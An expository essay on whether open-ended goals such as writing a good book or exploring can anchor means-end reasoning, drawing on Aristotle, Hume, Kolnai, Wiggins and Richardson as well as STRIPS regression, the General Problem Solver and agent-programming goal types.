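# Practical reasoning from final ends: can open-ended goals anchor means-end chains?

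## Ends, means and reasoning backward from a goal

Practical reasoning is reasoning about what to do, rather than about what is the case. Much of it connects means with ends. A person starts with a goal, looks for something that would bring it about, then for something that would bring that about, and stops when she reaches a step she can take now. Philosophers since Aristotle have disagreed about how much of practical reasoning fits this pattern, and about whether a person can reason about the goal itself. Open-ended goals make the disagreement harder to avoid. Goals such as "explore", "get a high score" and "write a good book" leave open what would count as achieving them, or describe something nobody could ever complete, so it is not obvious how anyone works backward from them.

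Reasoning backward is easy when the goal is definite. Suppose a cook wants a frosted cake on the table by 6:00. Frosting takes fifteen minutes, so the cake has to be cool by 5:45. Cooling takes an hour, so it has to come out of the oven by 4:45. It bakes for forty-five minutes, so it has to go in by 4:00. The batter takes half an hour to make. She has no eggs, and the trip to the shop takes another half hour, so she has to leave by 3:00. It is now 2:55, so she gets ready to go.

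Building a chain from the goal back to something one can do at once is called backward chaining, and planning algorithms in computer science use the same idea. *Instrumental Rationality*, a conference paper on reasoning in systems of several agents, lists what a full version of one link would need. The reasoner starts with an intention to bring about some goal. She then needs five premises: that the means would contribute immediately to the goal, that the goal is achievable, that the means is permissible, that no other means is preferable, and that the side effects do not outweigh the benefits. The conclusion is a decision to bring about the means. She repeats the scheme until she reaches a means she can carry out or runs out of time or other resources. The first premise presupposes that she can tell what would contribute to the goal, as she can when the goal is to make a cake.

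The goal of making a cake also determines when she can stop. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason and the Structure of Actions* describes Candace Vogler's theory of action, in which rationality includes stopping when the goal is reached. On Vogler's account, someone who keeps chopping nuts after finishing a salad is acting irrationally, because the chopping is no longer a step toward anything. From here on, a goal "anchors" a chain when it determines both what counts as a means to it and when the agent has done enough.

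A person pursues an instrumental end because it helps to bring about a further end, and a final end for its own sake. David Schmidtz (2008), in *Choosing Ends*, illustrates the difference with a two-mile run, which is a final end if he runs just to be out there running and an instrumental end if he runs to be healthy. A constituent means serves an end by being part of it rather than by causing it, as when he runs to get some aerobic exercise and the run is that exercise. These categories overlap, since a runner can want the run both for itself and for her health.

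By this test the cake is probably not a final end, because the cook wants it for a friend's birthday, and she wants the birthday to go well. Elizabeth Anscombe made this kind of repeated "why?" question central to the philosophy of action. In her example, a man moves his arm to work a pump, to send water up to a house, to poison the people inside, to bring about a change of regime. He also hopes for a better future, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he has too little sense of how the new regime would produce one for the hope to count as a further link. His chain is exact up to the change of regime, and beyond that there is only a vague aspiration. The cook's chain is similar, since "the birthday goes well" is much less definite than "the cake is on the table by six".

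### Aristotle's geometer

In the *Nicomachean Ethics* (Book III, chapter 3), Aristotle gives the classic statement of the view that deliberation begins only once the end is in place: "We deliberate not about ends but about means". A doctor does not deliberate about whether to heal, nor an orator about whether to persuade, nor a statesman about whether to produce law and order. Each assumes the end and asks how to reach it. If several means would work, he looks for the easiest and best. If only one would, he asks how to bring it about, and then how to bring about whatever that requires, until he comes to a first cause which "in the order of discovery is last". If he runs into an impossibility, such as needing money he cannot get, he gives up the search.

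Aristotle compares this person to a geometer analysing a construction. He does not spell the comparison out, but the first proposition in Euclid shows what he means. The task is to draw an equilateral triangle on a given line AB. The geometer imagines the triangle already drawn and asks where its third corner must be. It must be at the distance AB from both A and B, so it lies where two circles cross, one centred on A and one on B, each with radius AB. The geometer can draw circles, so he starts the construction with the step he reached last in his reasoning, just as the cook starts by putting on the shoes she thought of last.

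Deliberation also stops at particular facts. We perceive whether this is bread, or whether it has baked properly, and Aristotle adds that if we were always deliberating, we would go on to infinity. The end from which deliberation starts is an object of wish. A person can wish for immortality, or for a particular athlete to win, but she can choose only what she thinks her own efforts could bring about.

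On some readings, this passage rules out less than it first seems to. The quotation above is from W. D. Ross's translation. In another version, *Voluntary Action and Choice, and an Examination of Courage and Temperance*, we deliberate about "what conduces to the end", a phrase that would also cover the parts of an end. The philosopher David Wiggins later based a rival reading of Aristotle on this wider sense. Aristotle's examples are also all people whose professions set their ends. But in Book VI he describes practical wisdom as the ability to deliberate well about what conduces to "the good life in general", and no profession provides a working definition of that.

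A short passage in chapter 7 of *De Motu Animalium*, Aristotle's work on how animals move, bears more directly on open-ended goals. Aristotle asks why thought sometimes leads to action and sometimes does not, and answers with what scholars call the practical syllogism, a piece of reasoning about action. One premise concerns the good and the other the possible. According to *Is There Anything Logically Distinctive About Practical Syllogisms?*, the conclusion is either an action or a proposition that one should do something, followed immediately by the action. Interpreters still disagree about which of the two Aristotle meant. His longest example runs: I need a covering, a coat is a covering, so I need a coat; I ought to make what I need, so I make a coat. He then reasons backward from the coat. If there is to be a coat, there must first be B, and if B, then A, so one starts by getting A.

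The backward chain begins only at the coat. The step before it, from "a covering" to "a coat", replaces a general description of what the person needs with a more specific one, and does not identify a cause of anything. A blanket would have satisfied the general description just as well. In another of Aristotle's examples, a man reasons that he ought to create a good and that a house is good, and he immediately makes a house. Creating a good is about as open-ended as a goal can be, yet Aristotle gets from it to building a house with one premise. He may be leaving out steps, since the chapter is about what sets a body in motion and he remarks that the mind skips obvious premises. But "a house is good" does not explain why the man builds a house rather than a ship.

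### Hume and instrumentalism

For Aristotle, wish supplies the end. Hume argues in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), that reason cannot supply it. He holds that reason can only compare ideas, as in mathematics, or discover causes and effects. Mathematics alone moves nobody to act. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to know what sum will pay a debt. Discovering that one thing causes another moves a person only if she already cares about the cause or the effect. So the impulse to act comes from passion, Hume's broad word for desires and emotions, and reason only directs it. He then infers that reason cannot resist a passion either, because resisting would take a contrary impulse and reason alone cannot produce one. This is the basis for his famous claim that "Reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions".

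Hume also argues that a passion, like being thirsty or over five feet tall, does not represent anything, so it cannot contradict the truth as a false belief can. People call a passion unreasonable only when it rests on a belief in something that does not exist, or when the person chooses means that will not achieve her end. Even then, the mistake is in the judgment. Without such a mistake, Hume holds, no passion is contrary to reason, even that of a man who would rather see the whole world destroyed than have his finger scratched.

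On this view, reasoning can still have plenty of influence over what people want. Someone who wants a fruit because she thinks it is delicious stops wanting it once she learns that it is not, and she stops willing a means once she sees that it will not work. But reasoning has this influence only by changing beliefs about particular objects and their causes. Hume also lists a "general appetite to good" among the calm passions, and he does not explain how a person gets from such a general appetite to any particular thing worth doing.

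Later philosophers turned this picture into a doctrine called instrumentalism. In *Instrumentalism*, Fehige (2001) defines it as the view that our choice of means can be more or less rational but our ends cannot. Schmidtz distinguishes it from a weaker claim that hardly anyone would reject, that rational choice involves looking for effective means to one's ends. Instrumentalists add that it involves nothing else. Schmidtz quotes Bertrand Russell's claim that reason "has nothing whatever to do with the choice of ends".

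Instrumentalism has an obvious appeal. *Instrumental and Non-Instrumental Practical Reasoning* (1991), a Harvard dissertation written against the view, puts the case for it as a question: what could anyone offer in support of doing something, except that it serves a goal or desire the person already has? The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey of theories of action reports that instrumentalism is the default position in contemporary philosophy, but also that philosophers have refuted it many times in recent decades. Both can be true if the critics have refuted only particular formulations and the underlying thought survives, which is roughly Vogler's diagnosis.

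One difficulty is internal to instrumentalism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason* points out that "take the necessary means to your ends" is itself a norm, binding on people whether or not they want to comply with it. Someone who doubts that there are any objective norms needs a reason to exempt this one. The entry suggests that Hume may have doubted this norm too, in which case he was not an instrumentalist. Many philosophers now read the norm as a demand for coherence, which people can meet by either taking the means or giving up the end. That reading fits Aristotle's man who drops his project because he cannot get the money, but it doesn't help someone who cannot yet tell what the means would be.

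### Two questions in one dispute

The opposition to Aristotle and Hume begins with this last predicament. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on practical reason, people may want a successful career, or want to be loyal friends, and still not know what either would require of them. They have to specify such indeterminate ends before they can effectively search for means, even if they want only a good-enough result. The entry traces this idea to Aurel Kolnai, Wiggins and Henry Richardson. The title of Kolnai's 1962 paper, "Deliberation is of Ends", directly contradicts Aristotle.

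The entry also admits that this position offers no straightforward criteria for having specified an end well, and that it is often unclear when the specification is finished. This encourages the Humean suspicion that no reasoning is going on. On the other hand, it is hard to see how anyone could get clear about her largest ends without reasoning about them in some way.

Whether open-ended goals can anchor means-end chains depends on whether an end that nobody has yet settled can already guide action. This is separate from the question on which Hume and Kolnai disagree, which is whether reason can settle what a person's final ends should be. A Humean might hold that the end "explore" came from passion and that an explorer can nonetheless act on it straight away. Another Humean might agree about where it came from but insist that it guides nothing until some further passion, or a coin toss,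 makes it more definite. Someone who thinks that people can reason about their ends faces the same choice, since being able to refine an end does not show that one must refine it before acting.

In *Precis of rational powers in action*, Tenenbaum places indeterminate ends at the centre of instrumental reasoning. These are ends whose content leaves partly open what counts as realizing them, and he argues that a theory of instrumental rationality has to explain how people pursue them over time. His example in *Rational Powers in Action I* is writing a book, which leaves open how good the book needs to be, how long it should be, and when it must be finished. He goes on to claim that these are the only ends we have.

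If he is right, the cake is no exception. The cook fixed the time and the frosting but left open the flavour, the size and how good the cake had to be, and she still began reasoning about means. A defender of Kolnai's side can reply that she had already specified enough, since a baking time and a need for eggs presuppose something like a recipe. So the two sides may disagree less than they seem to, at least in this case, and the remaining question is how much an agent must settle before she starts.

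### Four goals that are harder than a cake

During the 1970s and 1980s, French government bodies and their main contractor, Matra Transport, spent about half a billion francs on a guided transport system called Aramis. Millgram (2008), in *Specificationism*, quotes the vision behind it, in which a traveller sits down, punches in a destination and reads the paper until the vehicle arrives, with no connections or intermediate stations. Anyone stuck in rush-hour traffic might want to build this at once, but Millgram asks "build what?", because the description was not yet definite enough for a supplier to bid on a part.

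The highest possible score in a game with no scoring limit is open in another way. A chess player can imagine a checkmate and reason back from it, but a player seeking the highest score has no final position to imagine, because every score leaves room for a higher one. This player can still tell immediately which of two scores is better, whereas the planners of Aramis could not have ranked two rival designs from that description alone. An end that always allows a better result is an unbounded end.

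Exploring need not have a product. Aristotle opens the *Nicomachean Ethics* by noting that some ends are activities and others are products apart from the activities, such as the ship that shipbuilding produces. Someone who wants to explore an unfamiliar valley may have no product in mind, no point at which she would call the exploring complete, and very little basis for choosing whether to go left or right.

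The last case is a teenager whom Schmidtz calls Kate. She knows she wants to do something with her life but has no idea what. She wants to have goals, in particular the goals that come with a career. She eventually decides on medical school and becomes a surgeon. Aristotle's doctor does not deliberate about whether to heal, but Kate is not yet a doctor. While she is choosing, she has no specific goal, such as curing a patient or winning a post, from which to reason backward.

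## Testing whether a goal can start a chain of means

Four questions help to tell whether a goal can start a chain as the cake does. Could the person recognise success if she saw it? Can she say what would have to hold just before success? Can she compare two candidate means? Can she tell from the goal when to stop? The cook can answer yes to all four. She can recognise a frosted cake, and she knows that the cake has to be cool before she frosts it, that a nearby shop is a better source of eggs than a distant one, and that she has finished once the cake is on the table.

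Plato's *Meno* contains an old version of the first question. Meno asks Socrates how he can inquire into something he doesn't know, and how he would realise that he had found it. Newell and Simon (1976), two of the founders of artificial intelligence, answer that stating a problem requires a test for solutions and a generator of possible solutions. A person has a problem when she knows what would pass the test but cannot immediately produce it. Checkmate is a simple test for having won at chess, but they knew of no person or machine with a procedure for generating a strategy that wins against every defence. So a goal can easily pass the first question while nearly all the work of achieving it remains.

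Recognising success is also easier than defining it. Many people can distinguish a funny joke from a dull one without being able to define funniness, so for them the goal "tell a funny joke" passes the test in the first question.

### What must hold just before success

Researchers in classical planning, the branch of AI that looks for sequences of actions leading to a goal, have made the second question exact. In a simple notation called STRIPS, a state of the world is a set of facts, and a goal G is a set of facts that must be true at the end. Each action has preconditions P, which must hold before anyone can perform it, a set A of facts that it adds, and a set D of facts that it deletes. Working backward through an action is called goal regression. The textbook section *Regression Planning* defines the new subgoal as what must be true immediately before the action so that the goal is true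 immediately after it. Suda (2013), in *Duality in STRIPS planning*, gives the formula:

G′ = (G \ A) ∪ P

The planner removes from G the facts that the action supplies and adds the facts that the action needs. The action must supply at least one fact in G and not delete any.

The cook's trip for eggs works as an example, with actions adapted from a shopping problem in lecture slides by the computer scientist Wheeler Ruml. Her goal is to be at home with eggs, so G = {at home, has eggs}. She is now at home without eggs, and the shop sells them.

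| Action, last one first | P | A | D | New subgoal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk home from the shop | at shop | at home | at shop | has eggs, at shop |
| Buy eggs | at shop, shop sells eggs | has eggs | nothing | at shop, shop sells eggs |
| Walk to the shop | at home | at shop | at home | at home, shop sells eggs |

Walking home supplies "at home" and deletes nothing in G, so replacing "at home" with the action's precondition, "at shop", leaves {has eggs, at shop}. Buying eggs supplies "has eggs" and requires her to be in a shop that sells them, so the subgoal becomes {at shop, shop sells eggs}. Walking to the shop supplies "at shop" and requires her to start at home, so the subgoal becomes {at home, shop sells eggs}. This is already true, so the search ends and she carries out the three actions in reverse order.

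As Suda explains, the ban on deletions makes the method correct because it guarantees that the action won't undo anything the goal requires. The requirement that the action supply part of the goal only saves effort. Suppose the cook tries regressing {has eggs, at shop} through buying bananas. Buying bananas achieves neither part of the goal, so both stay on her list, and she now also needs the shop to sell bananas. Any plan that meets this longer list would also have met the shorter one, so she can ignore the bananas.

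Regression can show what would have to hold just before success even when nobody can bring it about. Buying eggs satisfies both conditions for a possible final action, but regressing the original goal through it gives {at home, at shop, shop sells eggs}, and nobody can be in both places at once. The formula doesn't rule out such states, and Ruml counts unreachable states among the drawbacks of searching backward.

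### What a goal can leave open

The cook's goal specifies two facts and leaves everything else open. She can achieve it whether or not it rains, she brings home bananas, or she meets a neighbour. If the model of her afternoon contained twenty independent facts, each either true or false, 2¹⁸, or 262,144, different states would satisfy her goal. She doesn't have to choose among them. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011), a survey of planning methods, describes goal regression as a way to avoid picking a particular goal state to pursue.

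So incompleteness alone does not stop a goal from starting a chain of means. The cook who has not decided on a flavour can still plan if any flavour would do, because a chocolate cake and a lemon cake would both clearly satisfy her goal. But a writer who wants to write a good book might read a finished manuscript and still have no way to settle whether it satisfies her goal. More facts about the manuscript would not help her, because she lacks a rule or a capacity for judgment that would take her from those facts to a verdict.

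She would also have trouble with the formula, which requires a list of actions and the facts each one adds. No action she knows how to perform adds the fact "the book is good". She can work backward from "the book exists" to typing it up, and from there to a chair and a keyboard. But this chain covers only the parts of her goal that have known causes and leaves out "good", the part she cares about most.

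### Reducing the difference

Perhaps she could start from what is wrong with her current draft instead. In the late 1950s Newell, Simon and J. C. Shaw developed the General Problem Solver (GPS), a program that used means-ends analysis. The program compares the present state with the goal, picks out a difference, and looks up an action that tends to reduce it. If the action is not yet possible, making it possible becomes a subgoal.

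The difference between what the cook has and what she wants is the eggs. Buying eggs would remove that difference, but she can't buy them at home, so she needs to walk to the shop. Once she has the eggs, the new difference is that she is no longer at home, so she walks back. Means-ends analysis gives her the same plan as regression, but she starts planning from the purchase instead of the walk home.

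People often notice a shortcoming without having a complete picture of success, so this method seems better suited to open-ended goals. A novelist can see that her second chapter drags and cut it. However, *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (Simon, 1973) lists what GPS needed before it could begin: a description of the solution state or a test for it, a set of differences, tests to detect them, and a table connecting each difference with actions. The novelist has a few entries for such a table. She can use them to decide what to do this morning, but not to judge whether the book will be good once the chapter is shorter, or whether she should have been cutting a different chapter.

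### Fugues and houses

Around 1960, the psychologist Walter Reitman and the pianist Marta Sánchez tried to find out how far GPS could account for work of this kind. According to Eamonn Bell's talk *On fugues and functionalism* (2020), they recorded a composer thinking aloud at the piano while he wrote a fugue, a piece in which several melodic lines imitate one another. Near the start of the 150-page transcript, the composer tried out a second melody to accompany his main theme and immediately rejected it because it repeated the theme. Nobody had explicitly given him that requirement, and he could not have applied it before he had a theme. Later he wanted passages to suit the piano, which was not part of the assignment either.

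The composer began with one main constraint, that the result be a fugue, and even that was only partly specified. The other constraints emerged as he worked, a process Reitman called "constraint proliferation". Reitman concluded that the early versions of GPS could not capture some important aspects of this behaviour, and he built a rival program, Argus, which could work on a problem out of sequence and let unexpected ideas interrupt its work.

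Simon drew a more optimistic conclusion. He lists six marks of a well structured problem. The first is a definite criterion for testing any proposed solution, with a mechanical process for applying it. The others require, roughly, that the solver can represent the possible states, the moves between them and any relevant knowledge, that the representation is accurate about the outside world, and that all this takes a practicable amount of computation. An architect designing a house starts with none of this, unless she reuses a standard design. She has no definite test for a good design, and she could not list in advance every material or structure she might consider.

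On Simon's account, the architect makes progress by drawing further requirements from memory, reference books and specialists. Thinking about the house leads her to its floor plan and structure, then from structure to utilities, and from utilities to heating. She now has a problem with a definite test, such as keeping the rooms at 70 degrees when it is 5 below zero outside. Simon describes such work as well structured in the small and ill structured in the large. A solver like the General Problem Solver could handle each small problem, while a memory system keeps changing which problem the solver is working on. He saw no reason to think AI would need unknown kinds of process for such tasks.

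Simon acknowledges that solving one part of a design may undo the solution to another without the architect noticing, and that some requirements may never come to mind. He quotes a description of how the British Navy designed a battleship, with some fourteen departments settling the final details. The departments typically discovered late that their requirements overlapped, and had to compromise in conference. A house or ship can therefore pass every test its designers thought of and still fail to meet a requirement they overlooked.

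Simon also considers the objection that the real work is structuring a problem, and that solving it afterwards is routine. He and Newell had replied that, if so, only the first of a series of similar tasks would be a problem for anyone, since the solver could reuse its structure for the rest. This reply shows that a structured problem can still be hard to solve, but not that structuring is easy. Simon grants that structuring takes much of the effort.

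The debate about ill-structured problems often fails to distinguish the two kinds of openness that the cook and the writer illustrate. Reed, reconsidering Simon's proposal more than forty years later, characterises design problems as having incompletely specified initial, intermediate and goal states. But the goal of being home with eggs is also incompletely specified, and it causes no trouble. The architect's task is hard because the goal of "a house" does not include the standards by which she will judge the design. Those standards depend on what she remembers and whom she asks, so two competent architects could begin with the same words and solve different problems.

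### Comparing means

Someone choosing between two ways forward needs some basis for calling one better than the other. Georg Henrik von Wright analysed such judgments in *The Variety of Goodness*. Van Berkel, Lyon and Pascucci (2022) explain in *A logical analysis of instrumentality judgments* that, on his view, calling a knife good for chopping vegetables involves two connections. The first is causal and can be observed, since sharper knives cut vegetables more easily. The second is logical, since a sharper knife counts as better given the purpose of chopping vegetables. Anyone who accepts the purpose can check the judgment, so it is objective even though the purpose may not be.

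Van Berkel and colleagues turn this into a formal theory based on an agent's past experience. An action is a candidate instrument for a result if it has led to that result for the agent at least once. It is an excellent candidate if it has always done so, and a better candidate than another action if it has been more successful at guaranteeing the result. A candidate counts as an instrument now only if the agent expects it to work in the immediate future. That expectation can be wrong, so new experience can overturn these judgments.

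They offer two ways to measure success. The agent can rank actions by the proportion of times they worked, or she can require each action to pass a threshold, such as a minimum number of attempts. If scissors have opened three parcels out of three and a knife nineteen out of twenty, the scissors rank higher. But three parcels are not much evidence, and a rule that ignores anything tried fewer than ten times would leave only the knife. Without a threshold, someone who hits the bullseye with her first dart would have to call her throwing an excellent means of hitting it.

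Both measures count successes, so using them to answer the third question requires an answer to the first. A writer cannot say that outlining has produced good books more often than improvising has unless she can tell which books were good. A first-time writer has no record to consult. She could instead rely on advice or theory, which van Berkel and colleagues acknowledge as sources but leave for future work.

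Von Wright's knife example suggests a way around this dependence. A cook can rank knives by sharpness without deciding how finely to chop the vegetables. Similarly, a player who wants the highest possible score needs only an ordering of results to prefer a strategy that usually earns 900 points to one that usually earns 600, although neither ever "succeeds".

### Four kinds of open-ended goal

Open-ended goals can be sorted by which of the four questions they fail. The classification below is provisional rather than established, although it takes the names of two categories from Tenenbaum (indeterminate ends) and Schmidtz (maieutic ends).

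| Kind of end | Example | Recognise success? | Say what comes just before? | Compare means? | Know when to stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indeterminate | Write a good book | In clear cases | For the definite parts | Roughly | No |
| Unbounded | Get the highest possible score in a game without a ceiling | Never occurs | No | Yes | No |
| Activity | Explore a valley | Yes, while it lasts | For getting started | Barely | No |
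| Maieutic | Find a career | Yes | Up to the choice | No | Yes |

When an end is indeterminate, such as writing a good book, the results in the middle of the range are usually the hardest to judge. The writer can tell that a blank page is not a good book and might recognise a masterpiece.

No result satisfies an unbounded end, so regression has no final state to start from. A player who wants the highest score can pick a target, say 10,000 points, and work backward from it, but she has added that target to the goal herself. "Get a high score" can be satisfied, but it is indeterminate because it doesn't specify how high is high enough. Scores still have a clear order, unlike the possible results of "write a good book".

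The explorer can work out what she needs to start exploring by reasoning backward. To explore the valley she must be in it, so she needs a lift, and before that she needs boots. This chain of means ends when she arrives, and she still has to decide whether to go left or right.

A maieutic end is one that a person achieves by acquiring other ends. Kate, the teenager who wanted a career without knowing which, has such an end, and it does better on this test than one might expect. She would know if she had settled on a career. To settle on one, she needs options to consider, which she can find by talking to people or reading. Her difficulty is choosing between them, because surgery and accountancy satisfy "have a career" equally well, so the goal gives her no reason to prefer either.

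These categories overlap. Someone who wants to write the best book she possibly can has an end that is indeterminate and unbounded at once.

### Goals in agent programming

Programmers who build software agents have had to decide exactly when an agent should adopt a goal and when to drop it. *Goals in Agent Systems* (van Riemsdijk, Dastani and Winikoff, 2008) reviews the main types of goal. An achievement goal is to bring about some condition φ, written ◇φ ("eventually φ"). The agent drops it when it believes that φ holds or that a specified failure condition does. A maintenance goal is to keep φ true, written □φ ("always φ"). A perform goal is to carry out certain actions, and the agent drops it once a suitable plan has finished without failing.

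The cake is an achievement goal. A thermostat has a maintenance goal, since reaching the right temperature once does not finish its job. In the simplest version, which van Riemsdijk and colleagues call reactive, the agent suspends the goal while φ holds and reactivates it when φ becomes false. *Reasoning about Agent Programs using ATL-like Logics* (2012) gives the example of a robot that refuels whenever its fuel drops below a threshold. Proactive maintenance is harder, because the robot has to foresee and avoid situations where it would run low.

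The refuelling robot shows that a goal can completely fail the fourth question and still start good chains of means. The robot never finishes keeping its tank filled, but each time the fuel runs low, it has a definite state to reach and can plan backward from that. Exploring also has no finishing point, but it has nothing like the fuel threshold, which determines what the robot does next.

A programmer could instead make exploring a perform goal. In most such systems, the goal would then be little more than a label for retrieving a stored plan, such as "walk down every path once". The agent would stop after the last path, but the programmer's plan would set that stopping point, and a different plan stored under the same label would end somewhere else.

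Unbounded and indeterminate ends fit these types less well. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues define a goal as a set of preferred courses of events that the agent has chosen to put effort into bringing about. Such a set separates the preferred courses from the rest, but an unbounded end, such as getting the highest possible score, requires a ranking of all of them. The agent decides whether to drop an achievement goal by checking φ against its beliefs, and it cannot check an indeterminate φ, such as "the book is good", until someone has given it a way to tell.

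## Making a vague end specific before choosing means

When a goal does not come with a way to tell whether it has been achieved, someone has to supply one. Several philosophers think a person must do this before she can look for means. They call it specification, which means replacing a vague description of the goal with one definite enough to guide action. Millgram introduces the idea with Aramis, the French transit project. In his view, the original vision was too vague to act on, so the planners first had to finish deciding what they wanted.

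The vision left a lot undecided, including how many strangers would share a car and what would keep one car from running into the next. *X-morphising* (Laurier and Philo, 1999), a review essay on the sociologist Bruno Latour's book about Aramis, describes some of the engineers' answers. Small cars would travel in convoy without mechanical couplings, linked by electronic, optical and acoustic signals. Each would have its own computer, because a fast car could not wait for instructions from a central post. Stations needed a new track layout, and replacing the drivers raised a political issue with their union.

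These answers never settled into one agreed system. Politicians imposed modifications on the design and finance ministers imposed compromises, according to MIT Technology Review's *A Journey More Important than its Destination*. The project went through four phases, each larger and more expensive than the last, before the government ended it in 1987. That year the Paris transport authority, RATP, commissioned Latour to find out why it had failed, according to his former institute, the Centre de sociologie de l'innovation (2022). Laurier and Philo report that he concluded the people involved had too many different ideas of what Aramis was and made far too few compromises between them.

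So far this fits Millgram's use of the case. But Latour ultimately blames the belief in complete objects. People treated Aramis as finished, so it could not change in the ways that would have kept ministers, money and passengers attached to it. On this diagnosis, the planners' mistake was to stop specifying too early, not to start work before they had specified enough.

The history also shows engineers taking steps towards Aramis for about eighteen years, so it is hard to say that nobody could. They built prototypes and developed motors that other machines now use. Millgram could reply that each group of engineers had specified something by the time it built anything. But the groups had not all specified the same thing, so their steps did not produce a transit system.

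### Kolnai and Wiggins

In his 1962 paper, Kolnai takes the most radical position in this debate. Sylvan, in *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, groups him with Bernard Williams as holding that all genuinely practical reasoning is about ends. On this view, working out what will bring about a result is theoretical reasoning, like any other inquiry into causes. A passer-by who cared nothing for cakes could work out how long it takes the cook to walk to the shop, because that is a fact about the neighbourhood. But the cook has to decide whether the cake is worth an hour of her afternoon, and that is a question about her ends.

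Hume could accept nearly all of this, but he concluded that reason does not set ends. Kolnai concludes that deliberation must be about ends, because discovering causes isn't deliberation. Neither conclusion settles whether a vague end can guide a search for means. The cook deciding whether a cake is worth her afternoon already knows exactly what making one involves. Kolnai's argument shows that she can deliberate about something besides means, but not that she has to do so before looking for means.

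Wiggins (1980), in *Deliberation and Practical Reason* (first published in 1976), addresses the problem more directly by distinguishing two meanings of Aristotle's phrase "toward the end". A thing can be toward an end by causing it, as a drug relieves pain, and here the end is specific and settled beforehand. A thing can also be toward an end as a constituent of it, which means that its existence counts in itself as realizing the end, in part or in whole. The cook's trip to the shop helps to cause a good birthday, while sitting down with her friend to eat the cake is part of one.

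Aristotle says that we deliberate only about what is toward the end. If that phrase covers the constituents of an end as well as the means to it, then we can also deliberate about what the end consists in. A doctor could take health as the end and still ask what being healthy would mean for an eighty-year-old patient with a bad heart.

Wiggins also draws on Aristotle's claim that choice reveals character better than action does. He thinks this makes sense only if choice is a broad notion that includes different conceptions of the human end. A self-indulgent man's choices show what he mistakenly takes a good life to be. If choice concerned only efficient means, his choices would presumably show little more than his competence. Wiggins therefore concludes that, for Aristotle, discovering and specifying the end is partly an intellectual problem and belongs to practical wisdom. He adds that for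 Aristotle we wish for something because we think it good, not the other way around, so a wish can rest on a mistake about what is good.

Whether something counts as a cause or a constituent of an end depends on how someone describes the end. Wiggins lists a cloak as a clear case of a cause, since putting it on causes the body to be covered. But for the man in *De Motu Animalium* who needs "a covering", naming much the same garment makes the description of what he needs more specific.

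### Richardson's definition

Henry Richardson tries to define exactly what it is for one end to specify another. In *Ends in deliberation* (1994), a chapter of his book *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends*, he treats an end as an item that is central to deliberation about what to do, whether it only frames the problem or is itself open to deliberation. In the next chapter, *Specifying ends* (1994), he recognises that this may seem to settle the dispute only verbally, since an opponent can grant that people deliberate about their ends and still deny that they do it rationally.

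His definition goes back to a 1990 paper, "Specifying Norms as a Way to Resolve Concrete Ethical Problems", and has, roughly, four conditions. They fit an example of his that Sylvan discusses, in which a diner wants something light and vegetarian, sees that one salad on the menu qualifies, thinks it would be very nice, and decides to have it.

- The two items must be of the same type. An end specifies an end, and a prohibition specifies a prohibition. Here both are things the diner aims to do.
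- Anything that satisfied the new version would also satisfy the original, if both applied without exception. Whoever eats this salad eats something light and vegetarian.
- The new version must add substance, by saying for instance what, when, where, how or by whom. Here it says which dish.
- The additions must be relevant to the original. "Eat the salad while the waiter's shoelace is undone" adds a detail, but the detail has nothing to do with eating lightly.

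The phrase "without exception" is there because Richardson does not think our ends and norms are normally "absolute", meaning strictly universal across all possible acts. Someone can be really committed to "Help your friends" even if they would not help a friend rob a bank.

This is also why he distinguishes specification from deduction. "Always help a friend in need" and "Anna is a friend in need" together entail that one must help Anna, but they don't without the "always". Even a strict version of the diner's end would not have entailed eating the salad if there had also been a light vegetable soup. The entailment goes the other way, since eating the salad entails eating something light. Eating the salad also doesn't cause her to have eaten something light and vegetarian, because it is itself a way of doing so.

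*Specifying Specification* (2016) disputes the contrast with deduction, arguing that specification is very similar to deduction as legal theorists understand it. A judge applying a rule against vehicles in a park to an electric scooter might first decide that "vehicle" includes anything with a motor. The ruling then follows deductively. A defender of Richardson can accept this description and point out that the judge did the difficult part when she added the premise. Similarly, if the menu also has soup, the diner could deduce that she should order the salad from the premise that the salad is what she'll count as her light meal, but we would still have to explain how she arrived at that premise.

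### From a good book to a phone call

Consider again the writer who wants to write a good book, and suppose she grew up in a fishing village whose harbour has since closed. She might specify her end in these steps:

| Her end | What she has added | What she could do next |
|---|---|---|
| Write a good book | Nothing yet | Find a desk and a keyboard |
| Write a good book about the village | A subject | Read about the village, with no idea what to look for |
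| Write a good oral history of the village's last years of fishing | A form and a period | Look for people who remember those years |
| Write a good oral history from interviews with the surviving crews, mostly in their own words | Sources and a method | Ring the oldest of them, who is ninety-one |

Backward chaining can start from the last row. The chapters need transcripts, the transcripts need recordings, and the recordings need someone willing to talk. She has the old man's number, so she can phone him this afternoon.

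Each row meets Richardson's conditions only because it keeps the word "good". Suppose she dropped that word and aimed at an oral history that the crews would accept as accurate. She could then test the book by sending them the manuscript. But a dull book could pass, so satisfying the new end would no longer guarantee satisfying the old one. She would have changed her end, unless she believes that this kind of accuracy is all that makes such a book good.

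If she keeps the word, it has at least become easier to apply, because she has a better idea of what makes an oral history good than of what makes a book good. An oral history should, for example, let people speak at length and not hide their disagreements. After four rows of specifying, she knows a good deal about what counts as a means, but when she picks up the phone she still has no complete test for a good oral history and can't yet say how many interviews will be enough.

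### Fit with everything else she wants

The writer could instead have specified "a good book about the village" as a thriller. A thriller would satisfy the second row just as well, so that row gives her no reason to prefer either book. Richardson's Harvard dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends* (1986), proposes that a person should specify an end in the way that best fits with all her ends. Her trained perception of the situation helps her notice which ends are at stake. Richardson develops this from *phronesis*, Aristotle's term for practical wisdom, and extends it to ultimate ends, which a person values solely for their own sake.

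Suppose the writer is free only at weekends, wants to stay on good terms with the people she grew up with, and has told her mother that somebody ought to write down the old stories. The oral history serves several of her ends at once, and she can do the interviews at weekends. A thriller with recognisable villains would serve one of her ends at the expense of another, because it would upset many people in the village.

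She could have worked all that out at her desk, but the next step depends on perception. When she visits the old man, she notices that he changes the subject whenever she mentions a particular boat. She realises that he lost someone on it, and that she owes him some say over what she prints. Nobody could have told her this in advance, because it depends on what happened during the visit. She now changes her end again, to an oral history in which each speaker approves his own chapter.

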